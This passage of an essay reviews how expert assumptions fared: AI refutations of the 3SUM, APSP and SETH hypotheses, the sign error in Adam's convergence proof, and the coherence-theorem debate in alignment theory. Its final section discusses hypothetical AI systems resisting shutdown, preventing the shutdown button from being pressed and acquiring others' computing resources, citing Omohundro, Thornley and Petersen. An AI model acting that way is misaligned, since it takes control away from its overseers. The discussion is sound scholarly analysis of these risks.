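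Researchers have reason to make such assumptions. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) warns against too much scepticism, because a field that ignores all evidence short of proof won't learn the truth any faster. Labelling an assumption shows what else has to change if it fails, though it doesn't make anyone less confident in it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could publish a chart of the affected problems together with their refutation, and Brunner and colleagues soon had a table of old bounds and their replacements. In alignment, where people often leave their assumptions unstated, it could take much longer to work out which conclusions a refutation affects.

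### An idea left in a student's notes

Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who helped to write up the 3SUM refutation, had come close to finding it herself. In 2019 Jan van den Brand, Danupon Nanongkai and Thatchaphol Saranurak proposed a group of conjectures about multiplying a matrix by a vector that arrives later. As a hint, you get a list of vectors in advance that includes the one to come. You can prepare an answer for every vector on the list, or wait and compute only the one you need. They conjectured that no method is substantially faster than both of these.

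Vassilevska Williams was "completely convinced" that these conjectures were false. She thought of a simple way to refute them, by keeping only the parts of a fast matrix multiplication that the answer requires, but it failed when she tried it on the identities behind a well-known algorithm by Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. Her student Shyan Akmal tried a few more identities, also without success, and wrote up the attempts in notes that nobody touched after March 2023. The Anthropic model later used the same approach with an identity from Coppersmith's 1982 paper and refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, as well as these conjectures when the list of vectors is short enough.

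She then tested how close they had been, using two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. She gave them Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper with the 2019 conjectures, and told them not to use the internet. She first asked them to refute the conjectures by applying the approach in the notes to one of the two identities in Coppersmith's paper. Fable took 20 minutes and Opus 27. She then asked them to adapt the method to the overlap problem, and both succeeded in less than an hour. The refutations of 3SUM and APSP then follow from known reductions. When she asked for that last step anyway, both models drew the right conclusion but doubted it because it seemed too surprising.

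Without Akmal's notes, each model failed three times out of three, so the notes probably mattered, although each model had only one run with them. The prompts also drew on some hindsight. Vassilevska Williams knew by then which paper had the right identity, and the second prompt specified a lopsided version of the overlap problem that earlier work had rarely considered. But the models that failed had also been given that paper, Coppersmith's, and told to refute the conjectures, so the paper and the instruction weren't enough without the approach in the notes.

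Her account is better evidence than most of the recollections about the unit distance conjecture, because the notes date from three years before the refutation. It suggests that for 3SUM and APSP the immediate obstacle was a lack of follow-through. As she puts it, "none of us pushed hard enough and a machine did". She already disbelieved the conjectures she was attacking and had a method that would work, but she still had to try it on one more identity, from a paper that researchers in her area already used.

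Belief may still have mattered indirectly. She doesn't say that she doubted the 3SUM hypothesis itself, or that she realised in 2023 what else the approach could refute. If more people had doubted the hypothesis, somebody would have had a stronger reason to finish the work. People who believed it might also have reasoned that any method that would refute it must contain a mistake.

Ryan Williams, who believes SETH is false, told Peterman that he had tried to refute it in different ways since he was a graduate student. His attempts failed, often "in some completely catastrophic and ridiculous way", but studying the failures led him to solve other problems. He therefore found it useful to believe that SETH was false whether or not it was. Counting only successful refutations would leave out this benefit of trying.

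### Two conjectures that turned out to be true

AI systems also proved two major conjectures in the same area that autumn, including one that many experts had doubted. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about colouring the points of a network. Each connection has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, it is easy to find out how, because you can choose a colour for one point and follow the rules from there. According to the conjecture, the problem becomes very hard when almost all the rules can be satisfied, but not all. With enough colours, for example, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied from those in which at most 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as 3-SAT, up to a polynomial factor.

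In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an unexpectedly fast, though not polynomial, algorithm for this problem, and some researchers began to doubt that it was as hard as Khot had proposed. Opinions were still divided when Fortnow wrote his 2018 post. One reader advised patience, while another had just moved from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true" because of a new partial result. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, with a version in Lean. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

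The other conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and most experts believed it. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables the two still differ only in their plus and minus signs, but there are fast ways to compute the determinant and nobody had found one for the permanent. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs in November that no fast way exists, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

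| Claim | Opinion before | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | widely believed | false |
| APSP hypothesis | widely believed | false |
| ETH | widely believed | false |
| SETH | disputed | false |
| Unique Games Conjecture | disputed | true |
| VP ≠ VNP | widely believed | true |

Gasarch had favoured the first three and the Unique Games Conjecture, and scores himself one out of four. Of the four widely believed claims in the table, only VP ≠ VNP was true. The sample is small and heavily biased, so this poor record is only weak evidence against expert consensus. One algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, so they hardly count as separate failures.

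The bigger problem is that false claims of this kind are much easier to settle than true ones. Fortnow pointed out in 2018 that a single algorithm can show that a problem is easier than people thought, while showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms. ETH is an extreme case. A proof of ETH would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still open, so ETH could only have been settled so far by refuting it. Even the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a construction that translates one hard problem into another. Of the results in the table, only VP ≠ VNP required showing that something can't be done. If most of the field's widely believed hypotheses are true, they are probably still unproven and therefore missing from the table.

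These cases suggest that consensus was less reliable about exact limits than about broad differences. Experts were wrong that the exponent for 3SUM is exactly 2 and that 3-SAT needs fully exponential time. They were right that the permanent is far harder to compute than the determinant, and nothing so far contradicts their belief that 3-SAT is hard. A claim can be roughly right but false as stated, which matters a great deal if later arguments depend on the exact version.

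Gasarch has already suggested replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with the hypothesis that no algorithm for the problem has an exponent below 1.5. He gives no particular reason for choosing 1.5, which is another neat number. It would make sense to search hard for a counterexample before people start building on the new hypothesis.

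## The convergence of Adam: a false theorem in machine learning

Computer scientists knew that nobody had proved the 3SUM hypothesis or ETH, but a false claim can also come with a published proof. This happened with Adam, the default method for training neural networks, including large language models. Adam's inventors published a theorem that it converges on a certain class of problems. A few years later, three researchers at Google refuted the theorem with an example simple enough to check by hand, but Adam remained as popular as ever.

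### How Adam works

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce a loss that measures its errors. At each step the computer takes a small batch of data and calculates the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The simplest method, gradient descent, moves each parameter downhill in proportion to its slope. But some slopes can be thousands of times steeper than others, so it is hard to find a step size that suits every parameter.

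Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed dividing each parameter's steps by the recent size of its own gradients. At step t, Adam does the following for each parameter:

1. Calculate the gradient g.
2. Update a running average of recent gradients, m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
3. Update a running average of their squares, v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
4. Divide m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, because both averages started at zero and are too small at first.
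5. Subtract αm/(√v + ε) from the parameter, where α is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The closer β₁ and β₂ are to 1, the longer old gradients influence Adam's updates. The defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, with a step size of 0.001. On the first step, the corrected m is g and the corrected v is g², so a parameter moves by almost exactly 0.001 whether its gradient is 0.01 or 1,000.

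Kingma and Ba's theorem is about a game in which Adam picks a point at each step before that step's loss function is revealed. Adam's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single point, chosen with hindsight. The theorem assumes that the loss functions are convex, which rules out separate valleys, that their gradients are bounded, and that the step size at step t is proportional to 1/√t. Kingma and Ba concluded that the average regret over T steps is at most a constant divided by √T, so in the long run Adam should do as well, on average, as the best fixed point.

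### Three steps that lead the wrong way

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), first presented in 2018, refuted the convergence theorem with an example that has a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, with C above 2. If C is 3, the losses over three steps add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best fixed value of x is −1 and the worst is 1.

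They set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. The theorem allows both values. Once v has settled into a repeating cycle, Adam makes these moves, in multiples of the current step size:

| Loss | Gradient | √v | Adam's move | Gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −x | −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −x | −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Total | | | +0.68 | −1 |

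The large gradient raises v just before Adam divides by √v, so it shrinks its own step to about 1. Its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the next two steps, so the small gradients produce steps that are nearly as long. Two steps to the right outweigh one to the left, and x drifts towards +1. The steps get shorter over time, but a sum of terms like 1/√t grows without bound, so x still reaches +1. From then on, Adam's loss exceeds that of the best point by about 2 every three steps, and its average regret approaches 2/3 instead of zero.

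These settings are unusual, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that such an example exists for every fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the defaults. The large gradient in these examples is bigger and occurs less often. They ran one with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, in which the loss was 1010x once every 101 steps and −10x otherwise. The total over a cycle is 10x, so the best point is again −1, but Adam again went to +1.

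They looked for such a failure because Adam and similar methods had sometimes failed to converge in practice, for example when a model had to choose among a very large number of possible outputs. In such cases a few batches gave large, informative gradients whose influence faded too quickly.

### A factor with the wrong sign

The main error in the original proof concerns √v/α, the inverse of Adam's effective step size. The argument has to limit a sum of terms of the form

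(distance from the best point)² × (change in √v/α since the last step).

Replacing every distance with the largest possible one simplifies the sum, but it gives an upper limit only if the second factor is never negative. For example, replacing 2 with 4 in −5 × 2 makes the product smaller. Kingma and Ba assumed that the factor was never negative. In the example above, √v drops from 2.86 to 1.31 right after the large gradient, while α hardly changes, so the factor is negative.

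The proof relies on an unstated assumption that Adam's effective step size never grows, a hidden lemma of the kind Lakatos described. Anyone who tried to write the proof in Lean would have had to prove that the factor is nonnegative, and would have gotten stuck there.

Reddi and colleagues changed the algorithm so that the assumption holds. Their version, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current v. In the three-step example, the divisor then stays at 2.86, and the moves are −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, which together take x towards −1. In their experiments on small image-recognition tasks, AMSGrad did better than Adam.

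The proof for AMSGrad was also wrong. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found a step that replaces the current value of 1/(1 − β₁) with its largest value, which is invalid because the quantity it multiplies can be negative. This is the same kind of sign mistake, and it came from the original Adam proof. Tran and Le also found it in three other papers. Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof 12 days later, and AMSGrad's guarantee still holds with a slightly weaker bound.

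The people who exposed one sign error in the proof had copied another from it. A reader who saw the argument in five papers might have counted five independent checks, but most of those papers probably took the step from an earlier one.

### Choosing the problem before the settings

The conference that gave the refutation a best-paper award in 2018 gave the Adam paper its Test of Time award in 2025. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual settings for language models, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, fall in the range where the 2018 counterexamples apply. It explains the apparent conflict between the counterexamples and Adam's use in practice by the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas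 people training a model start with a problem and then tune the settings. Their earlier conference paper, *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), had already noted that the counterexample needs a different problem for each pair of settings.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges if β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ < √β₂. A large β₂ makes v change slowly, which prevents the sudden jumps in step size that invalidated the original proof. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge. When no single point is best for every batch, Adam only gets near a point where the overall slope is zero, and a larger β₂ brings it closer.

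Reddi and colleagues had anticipated this remedy but disliked it because they expected it to need separate settings for every parameter, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive method. Zhang and colleagues show that one pair of settings for the whole problem is enough. They also tried 2,500 pairs on each of two image datasets, and Adam did well with almost any β₁ as long as β₂ was large.

Their theorem still doesn't cover real training runs. It requires 1 − β₂ to be less than a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the dataset. If that constant were 1, the default settings would qualify with three batches but not with four. Zhang and colleagues don't claim the fifth power is necessary. The theorem does match experience in requiring a larger β₂ when the dataset is split into smaller batches. In one set of experiments they cite, on a language model with 1.2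 billion parameters, the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more.

The counterexample has also become stronger. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) showed that the three-step example works against every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂, including those with β₁ ≥ √β₂, which the 2018 paper had left open. C only needs to be slightly above 2. The example still works when the losses come in random order, and it extends to newer methods such as AdamW and Muon. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because C again depends on the settings.

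The range of C above 2 for which Adam goes the wrong way varies enormously with the settings. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that it extends from 2 to about 9.9. With the default settings, it extends only about 0.00005 above 2, and the average regret is then less than 0.00004 per step. If someone had searched for a counterexample by simulating three-step cycles with C chosen at random between 2 and 10, nearly every attempt would have succeeded at the first settings, but only about one in 150,000 would have at the defaults. A search limited to the settings people use could easily have missed the error, even though the theorem covered other settings too.

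### Why the practice survived

Adam's users lost little when the theorem turned out to be false, because it had never covered what they were doing. It assumed a convex loss and a β₁ that shrinks during training, but neural networks have nonconvex losses and most people keep β₁ fixed. Kingma and Ba said in the original paper that their analysis did not apply to nonconvex problems, and relied on experiments to show that Adam worked on them. Every later training run tested Adam again. If it had stalled, people would have seen the loss stop falling and tried something else.

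But this success was hardly evidence for the theorem. The theorem was that Adam never fails on a whole class of problems, and Adam would probably have worked about as well on ordinary neural networks whether or not that was true. Someone who took Adam's popularity as a sign that the proof must be sound would have made the error Nickerson described.

The refutation was still useful because it explained failures that people had seen but not understood, gave them a reason to raise β₂, and led to several new algorithms. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees.

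When people cite any other theorem in support of a practice, it is worth asking what evidence would remain if the theorem were false. Adam still had evidence from thousands of training runs. A proof might be the only evidence that a safety measure will hold in situations too dangerous to test, so an undetected sign error in that proof could do far more harm.

### What AI systems have found in machine learning theory

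AI systems have since settled several claims in machine learning theory, but the known cases are mostly open questions or modest conjectures. The case closest to a refuted belief, from Suvrit Sra's collection of counterexamples, *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, concerns a conjecture he published with Zelda Mariet in 2015.

The conjecture is about determinantal point processes, which are probability models for choosing varied subsets, such as search results that don't repeat one another. The model uses a table L with a weight for each item on the diagonal and the similarities between items elsewhere. With two items, the probabilities of choosing only the first, only the second, both or neither are proportional to L₁₁, L₂₂, L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂² and 1. The more similar two items are, the less often the model chooses them together.

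Mariet and Sra had an algorithm that learns L from examples by repeatedly updating it, with a number a controlling the size of each update. They proved that an update with a = 1 never makes the examples less probable. Larger values often worked well in experiments, so they conjectured the same for every a ≥ 1 that keeps L a valid table.

In August 2026 GPT-5.6 found a counterexample with two items and a = 5. The data consist of three observations: the first item alone, the second alone, and both together. Before the update, the model gives "both" a probability of 57 per cent, which is too high because it is only one of the three observations. The update overshoots and reduces it to 10 per cent. The geometric mean of the three observations' probabilities falls from 27.2 to 24.9 per cent, so the fit gets worse.

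One could object that a = 5 is too large a step. The updated table is valid, so the step is feasible in the ordinary sense, but Mariet and Sra also gave a formula for a range of a that is guaranteed to be feasible, and for this table that range ends at about 1.9. Sra's account uses both meanings of "feasible". Someone who had always meant the guaranteed range could say that the conjecture survives until there is a counterexample with a smaller step. Sra co-wrote the conjecture and accepts the refutation, which weakens the objection, but even an author's own claim can turn out to have two readings once someone attacks it.

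The same collection includes a question on which nobody had taken a side. The Nyström method approximates a large matrix using a few of its columns. Choosing the columns one at a time, always taking the most helpful, is easier to justify if each column helps less when you already have more of the others. In 2026 Mark Fornace asked for a proof or disproof of this property for two classes of matrices. In July Matthew Colbrook proved it for the narrower class and disproved it for the broader one. In August OpenAI's Codex independently found a four-by-four counterexample for the broader class, in which adding the third column reduces the error by 0.0901 if you have only the second, but by 0.0903 if you also have the fourth.

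More data does not always make a model's predictions better on average, though OpenAI says people often assume it does. Tom Viering, Alexander Mey and Marco Loog posed an open problem about this at a 2019 conference, and later research showed that the assumption often fails, even in very simple cases.

For example, suppose that 999 points in every thousand have x = 0.1 and y = 1, while the remaining one has x = 1 and y = 1. You want to predict y with a line y = wx, choosing w to minimise the squared error on your data. With one data point, you almost always get w = 10, which is right for the common points. With two, you are twice as likely to have drawn a rare point, which pulls w down to about 1.1 and makes the predictions for the common points much worse. The expected squared error rises from 0.0817 to 0.0824.

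Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, studied a narrower version of the question for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. People had already shown that more data does not always reduce the expected error. GPT-5.2 Pro helped to prove that it always does when you fit a normal distribution to normally distributed data.

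No AI system in these cases refuted a theorem that a machine learning paper presented as proved, as Reddi and colleagues did with Adam's convergence theorem. Heilman and Mohanty extended that refutation with help from ChatGPT 5.5, but they mention only that it assisted with the manuscript. AI models can refute published theorems, though, as GPT-5.6 did with the 2026 algebra theorem in Sra's collection. The lack of similar cases in machine learning may simply mean that few people have asked models to check the field's published proofs.

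## Coherence arguments: a claim about rational agents in alignment theory

The false theorem about Adam came with a written proof, so critics could look for the step that failed. Alignment researchers have long relied on the claim that an agent leaves itself open to exploitation unless it maximises expected utility. From this they argue that advanced AI systems, which should learn to avoid exploitation, would come to act as utility maximisers. Many of them also described the claim as a theorem, but the theorems they cited establish other things.

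A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An action with a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 3. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose it over a guaranteed outcome worth 2, but not over one worth 4.

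### From exploitation to resisting shutdown

Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), an agent is exploited when it loses resources without getting a benefit that makes up for the loss by its own standards. Competition and natural selection create pressure to remove weaknesses that allow this, but only those that a rival is already exploiting. An AI that can examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove it in advance, if doing so didn't take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that almost all sufficiently powerful AI systems would converge on the rational agent of economics, however people had built them.

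The conclusion matters because of what a utility maximiser would do. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, which would try to stop people from switching it off because it couldn't play chess afterwards. It would also try to acquire more computing power and energy, even if they belonged to someone else, because these help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), found such arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offered formal models of them.

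The standard defence of the underlying claim is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field of alignment. He describes a large family of coherence theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He claims only that people could describe an AI's choices as if it had a utility function, not that it must store one somewhere. He also allows that perfect coherence takes too much computation, but argues that a machine will still look coherent to us if its mistakes are too subtle for us to notice.

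A footnote to the essay admits that its demonstrations are not proofs, but "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

### How a money pump works

In Yudkowsky's simplest demonstration, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than itself.

Suppose this person is about to get a mushroom pizza. They pay a penny to change it to pineapple, then accept a free change to onion, then a free change to mushroom. They are back to mushroom and have one penny less. Someone could repeat the offers until the person ran out of money, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

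The pump works only if the person never thinks ahead. If they know which offers are coming, they can predict that they would swap onion for mushroom at the end. Accepting onion would therefore leave them with mushroom, and they prefer pineapple to mushroom. So they pay their penny, keep the pineapple pizza and refuse the next offer. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection to the standard pump, in which the agent treats every choice as its last. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends money pump arguments against the standard objections in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022).

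Yudkowsky also gives an example without a cycle. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. This leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange, so her inconsistent exchange rates have lost her three apples for nothing. Yudkowsky calls her strategy dominated because another available strategy would have left her with more of one fruit and no less of the other.

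This shows that Alice shouldn't trade at inconsistent rates, but not that she needs a rate at all. If she had no idea how to compare apples with oranges and refused every trade, she would still have all her fruit.

### When neither option is better

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) bases a critique of the whole argument on this gap. Thornley distinguishes two reasons why an agent might not prefer either of two options. It may be indifferent between them, as most people are between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. Adding one more bill to either pot makes people prefer that pot. Or the agent may have a preferential gap, in which case a small improvement to one option doesn't create a preference. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

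An agent has complete preferences if it has no such gaps. Completeness is therefore a substantive assumption, even though an agent always has to choose something. A person who has to pick between the egg and the album will pick one, but the choice may be arbitrary.

A utility function cannot represent preferences with gaps. Suppose an agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg with a one-dollar fee (A−), but has no preference between either of these and the album (B). If having no preference meant equal utility, A and A− would both have the same utility as B, and so the same as each other, which contradicts the agent's preference for A over A−.

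This agent also seems vulnerable to a money pump. It starts with A, and someone offers to exchange A for B. It has no preference between the two, so it might accept. The same person then offers A− for B, and again it might accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A−, even though it prefers A and could have kept it.

However, the agent can refuse either trade without acting against any preference, whereas a short-sighted person's preferences in the pizza example require every trade. The agent can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it will refuse A− and keep B.

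Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. If it gives up A and then has to choose between B and C, the policy rules out B, so the agent apparently has to take C, which is worse. But by transitivity it also prefers A to C, so an agent that saw this choice coming would have kept A. If the agent can't foresee the choice, you can blame any loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

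### What the cited theorems assume

Researchers who invoked coherence theorems usually had a few famous results in mind. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
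- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem would support the coherence argument only if violating any of the four conditions exposed an agent to a loss. The theorem doesn't show this, and each condition needs a separate argument. Thornley examines the other results that people had cited and finds a gap in each.

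| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Expected utility follows from the four conditions, and they from it | Any link to exploitation |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives probabilities from preferences | Any link to exploitation |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A similar result in a different framework | Any link to exploitation |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability lead to bets with a guaranteed loss | Any constraint on preferences |
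| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and exploitation |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | An argument for complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest, since it does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes completeness. In a 2007 paper, Omohundro tried to derive expected utility directly from the absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley argues that this derivation also overlooks completeness (a "hidden lemma", in Lakatos's term), because it treats preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option.

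Gustafsson argues explicitly for completeness, and claims to have compelling money pumps for it and for transitivity and independence. The pump for completeness is the one with A, B and A−, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three conditions assume complete preferences, so if the completeness pump fails, those conditions lose their support too.

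The disagreement comes partly from asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and one can reasonably wonder why an egg that is no longer on offer should affect the choice between the album and the egg with a fee. If rational choice depends only on what can still happen, Thornley's policy is irrational. But the coherence argument is a prediction about AI systems, and a system that keeps a record of the offers it has declined could easily follow the policy, whether or not the policy is rational.

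Even an agent that meets all of Savage's conditions can be willing to give up a guaranteed gain for nothing. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) presents proofs of this by its author and Jingni Yang, and *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) analyses the same problem. Savage's conditions allow an agent to be certain that some positive whole number will come up while giving each particular number a probability of zero. Suppose a ticket pays 1/n units of utility if the number is n, so it always pays something. The numbers up to a million have a combined probability of zero, and every larger number pays less than a millionth, so the ticket's expected utility is less than a millionth. The same argument works for any other limit, so the expected utility must be zero, and an agent that maximises expected utility would be willing to swap the ticket for nothing.

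This example needs infinitely many possibilities, so it is unlikely to matter for a real machine. The first of these works also calls its implications for alignment speculative. But the example means that the usual slogan, that maximising expected utility protects an agent from dominated choices, holds only under certain conditions, as does its converse.

### A contract between two pizza eaters

Thornley had a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences. If an AI is exactly indifferent between running for one more day and shutting down now, one extra dollar of profit from running longer is enough to make it resist shutdown. If it has a preferential gap between the two options, an extra dollar wouldn't make it prefer either one, so Thornley proposed designing agents with a preferential gap between being shut down early and being shut down late.

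The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such gaps tend to disappear. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that nothing was wrong with incomplete preferences, but Nate Soares, who had helped formalise Omohundro's argument, changed Wentworth's mind. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the others.

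Suppose that on 20 evenings John and David have mushroom pizza and could switch to anchovy, and on 40 other evenings they have anchovy and could switch to pepperoni. John vetoes every switch to anchovy and David vetoes every switch to pepperoni, so they eat 20 mushroom pizzas and 40 anchovy. They could instead sign a contract in advance under which John gives up his veto and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, they would then eat 20 pepperoni pizzas instead of the 20 mushroom, and still eat 40 anchovy. Both expect to be better off, and after the coin toss a utility function fits their joint choices. If David gives up his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, they still have no preference between pepperoni and anchovy but now prefer both to mushroom, so pepperoni and anchovy can have the same utility.

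Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They acknowledge that the argument works only if John and David agree about which offers are likely and their bargaining doesn't break down. John and David also have to be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. That combination seems odd for a single agent, but it could arise if a far-sighted designer, or a training process, shaped the preferences of a short-sighted system.

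The argument depends heavily on its assumption about foresight. John and David lose out because each vetoes any change that looks worse to him at the time. An agent that could foresee a chance to change mushroom to anchovy and then anchovy to pepperoni would take both steps without a contract, because it prefers the result. An agent that can't foresee the second step doesn't know it is missing anything, so it has no reason of its own to change its preferences.

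### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) formalized the informal exchange in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen's decision rule slightly refines one that the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed in 2015. The agent looks ahead and discards every plan that is worse than another available plan. It picks freely among the rest, except that it avoids plans that were worse than an alternative it had earlier.

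Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences is invulnerable if it plans ahead with this rule, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. A similar rule without the comparison to earlier alternatives doesn't guarantee invulnerability, even for an agent that reasons backwards from its later choices.

Petersen also asks whether the agent's gaps disappear in practice as it makes more choices, a process the post calls trammelling. Some gaps can close when the agent discovers new options, but only to a limited extent. Suppose it can rank eggs against eggs and albums against albums, but never an egg against an album. Its choice between the best egg and the best album remains arbitrary, however many new eggs and albums it discovers.

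When the agent does foresee its options, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument instead of a theorem. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water picks hay at random and starts walking towards it. You can now predict where the mule will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along.

A couple of months later, a reader who had worked through the post objected that this distinction doesn't help with shutdown. As the reader understood it, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. It might happen to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop people from pressing it, even though its preferences would also have permitted a different plan.

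The objection seems sound, though it doesn't affect the theorems. Petersen's results counter the claim that incomplete preferences lead to exploitation. They don't show that an agent with such preferences will accept shutdown, because an agent that lacks a preference between two outcomes may leave the button alone but doesn't have to. A safe design would need a further rule against interfering with the button.

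### Where the dispute stands

The two sides agree on more than their posts' titles suggest. In the comments on Thornley's post, a critic offered a small coherence theorem about an agent that states, for every pair of possible worlds, how much it would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip costs the agent money overall, its preferences can't contain a cycle. The proof takes two lines, since any cycle would be a round trip on which the agent pays.

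Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles, which is much less than establishing expected utility. The critic then agreed that no theorem derives expected utility from the absence of dominated strategies alone, which is what Thornley meant by a coherence theorem. But the critic found that definition strange, because a summary of a theorem in ordinary English always leaves out some conditions. On this view, researchers had only omitted a detail. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an encyclopedia-style page, does warn about caveats and summarizes the theorems only "broadly speaking".

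Whether this abbreviation was harmless depends on how people used the conclusion. Completeness matters if someone proposes to make AI safer by giving up that condition. Thornley's appendix also quotes more than a dozen passages, several of which state without qualification that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will lose things it values.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether training gives AI systems complete preferences. No theorem shows that a competent agent must have them, but training might still produce them through a mechanism such as Wentworth and Lorell's contract. Only experiments on trained systems can show how strong that mechanism is.

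The case for AI risk also doesn't depend on coherence alone. The critic thinks that the claim that an AI will pursue goals needs a separate argument, and that plausible ones exist. Removing the coherence argument takes away one reason to expect utility maximisers.

### Did anyone look?

The coherence argument had circulated for about fifteen years when Thornley wrote, and checking it required only looking up the theorems. Critics had repeatedly attacked a different part of the argument, so its history resembles field-wide confirmation bias but is more complicated.

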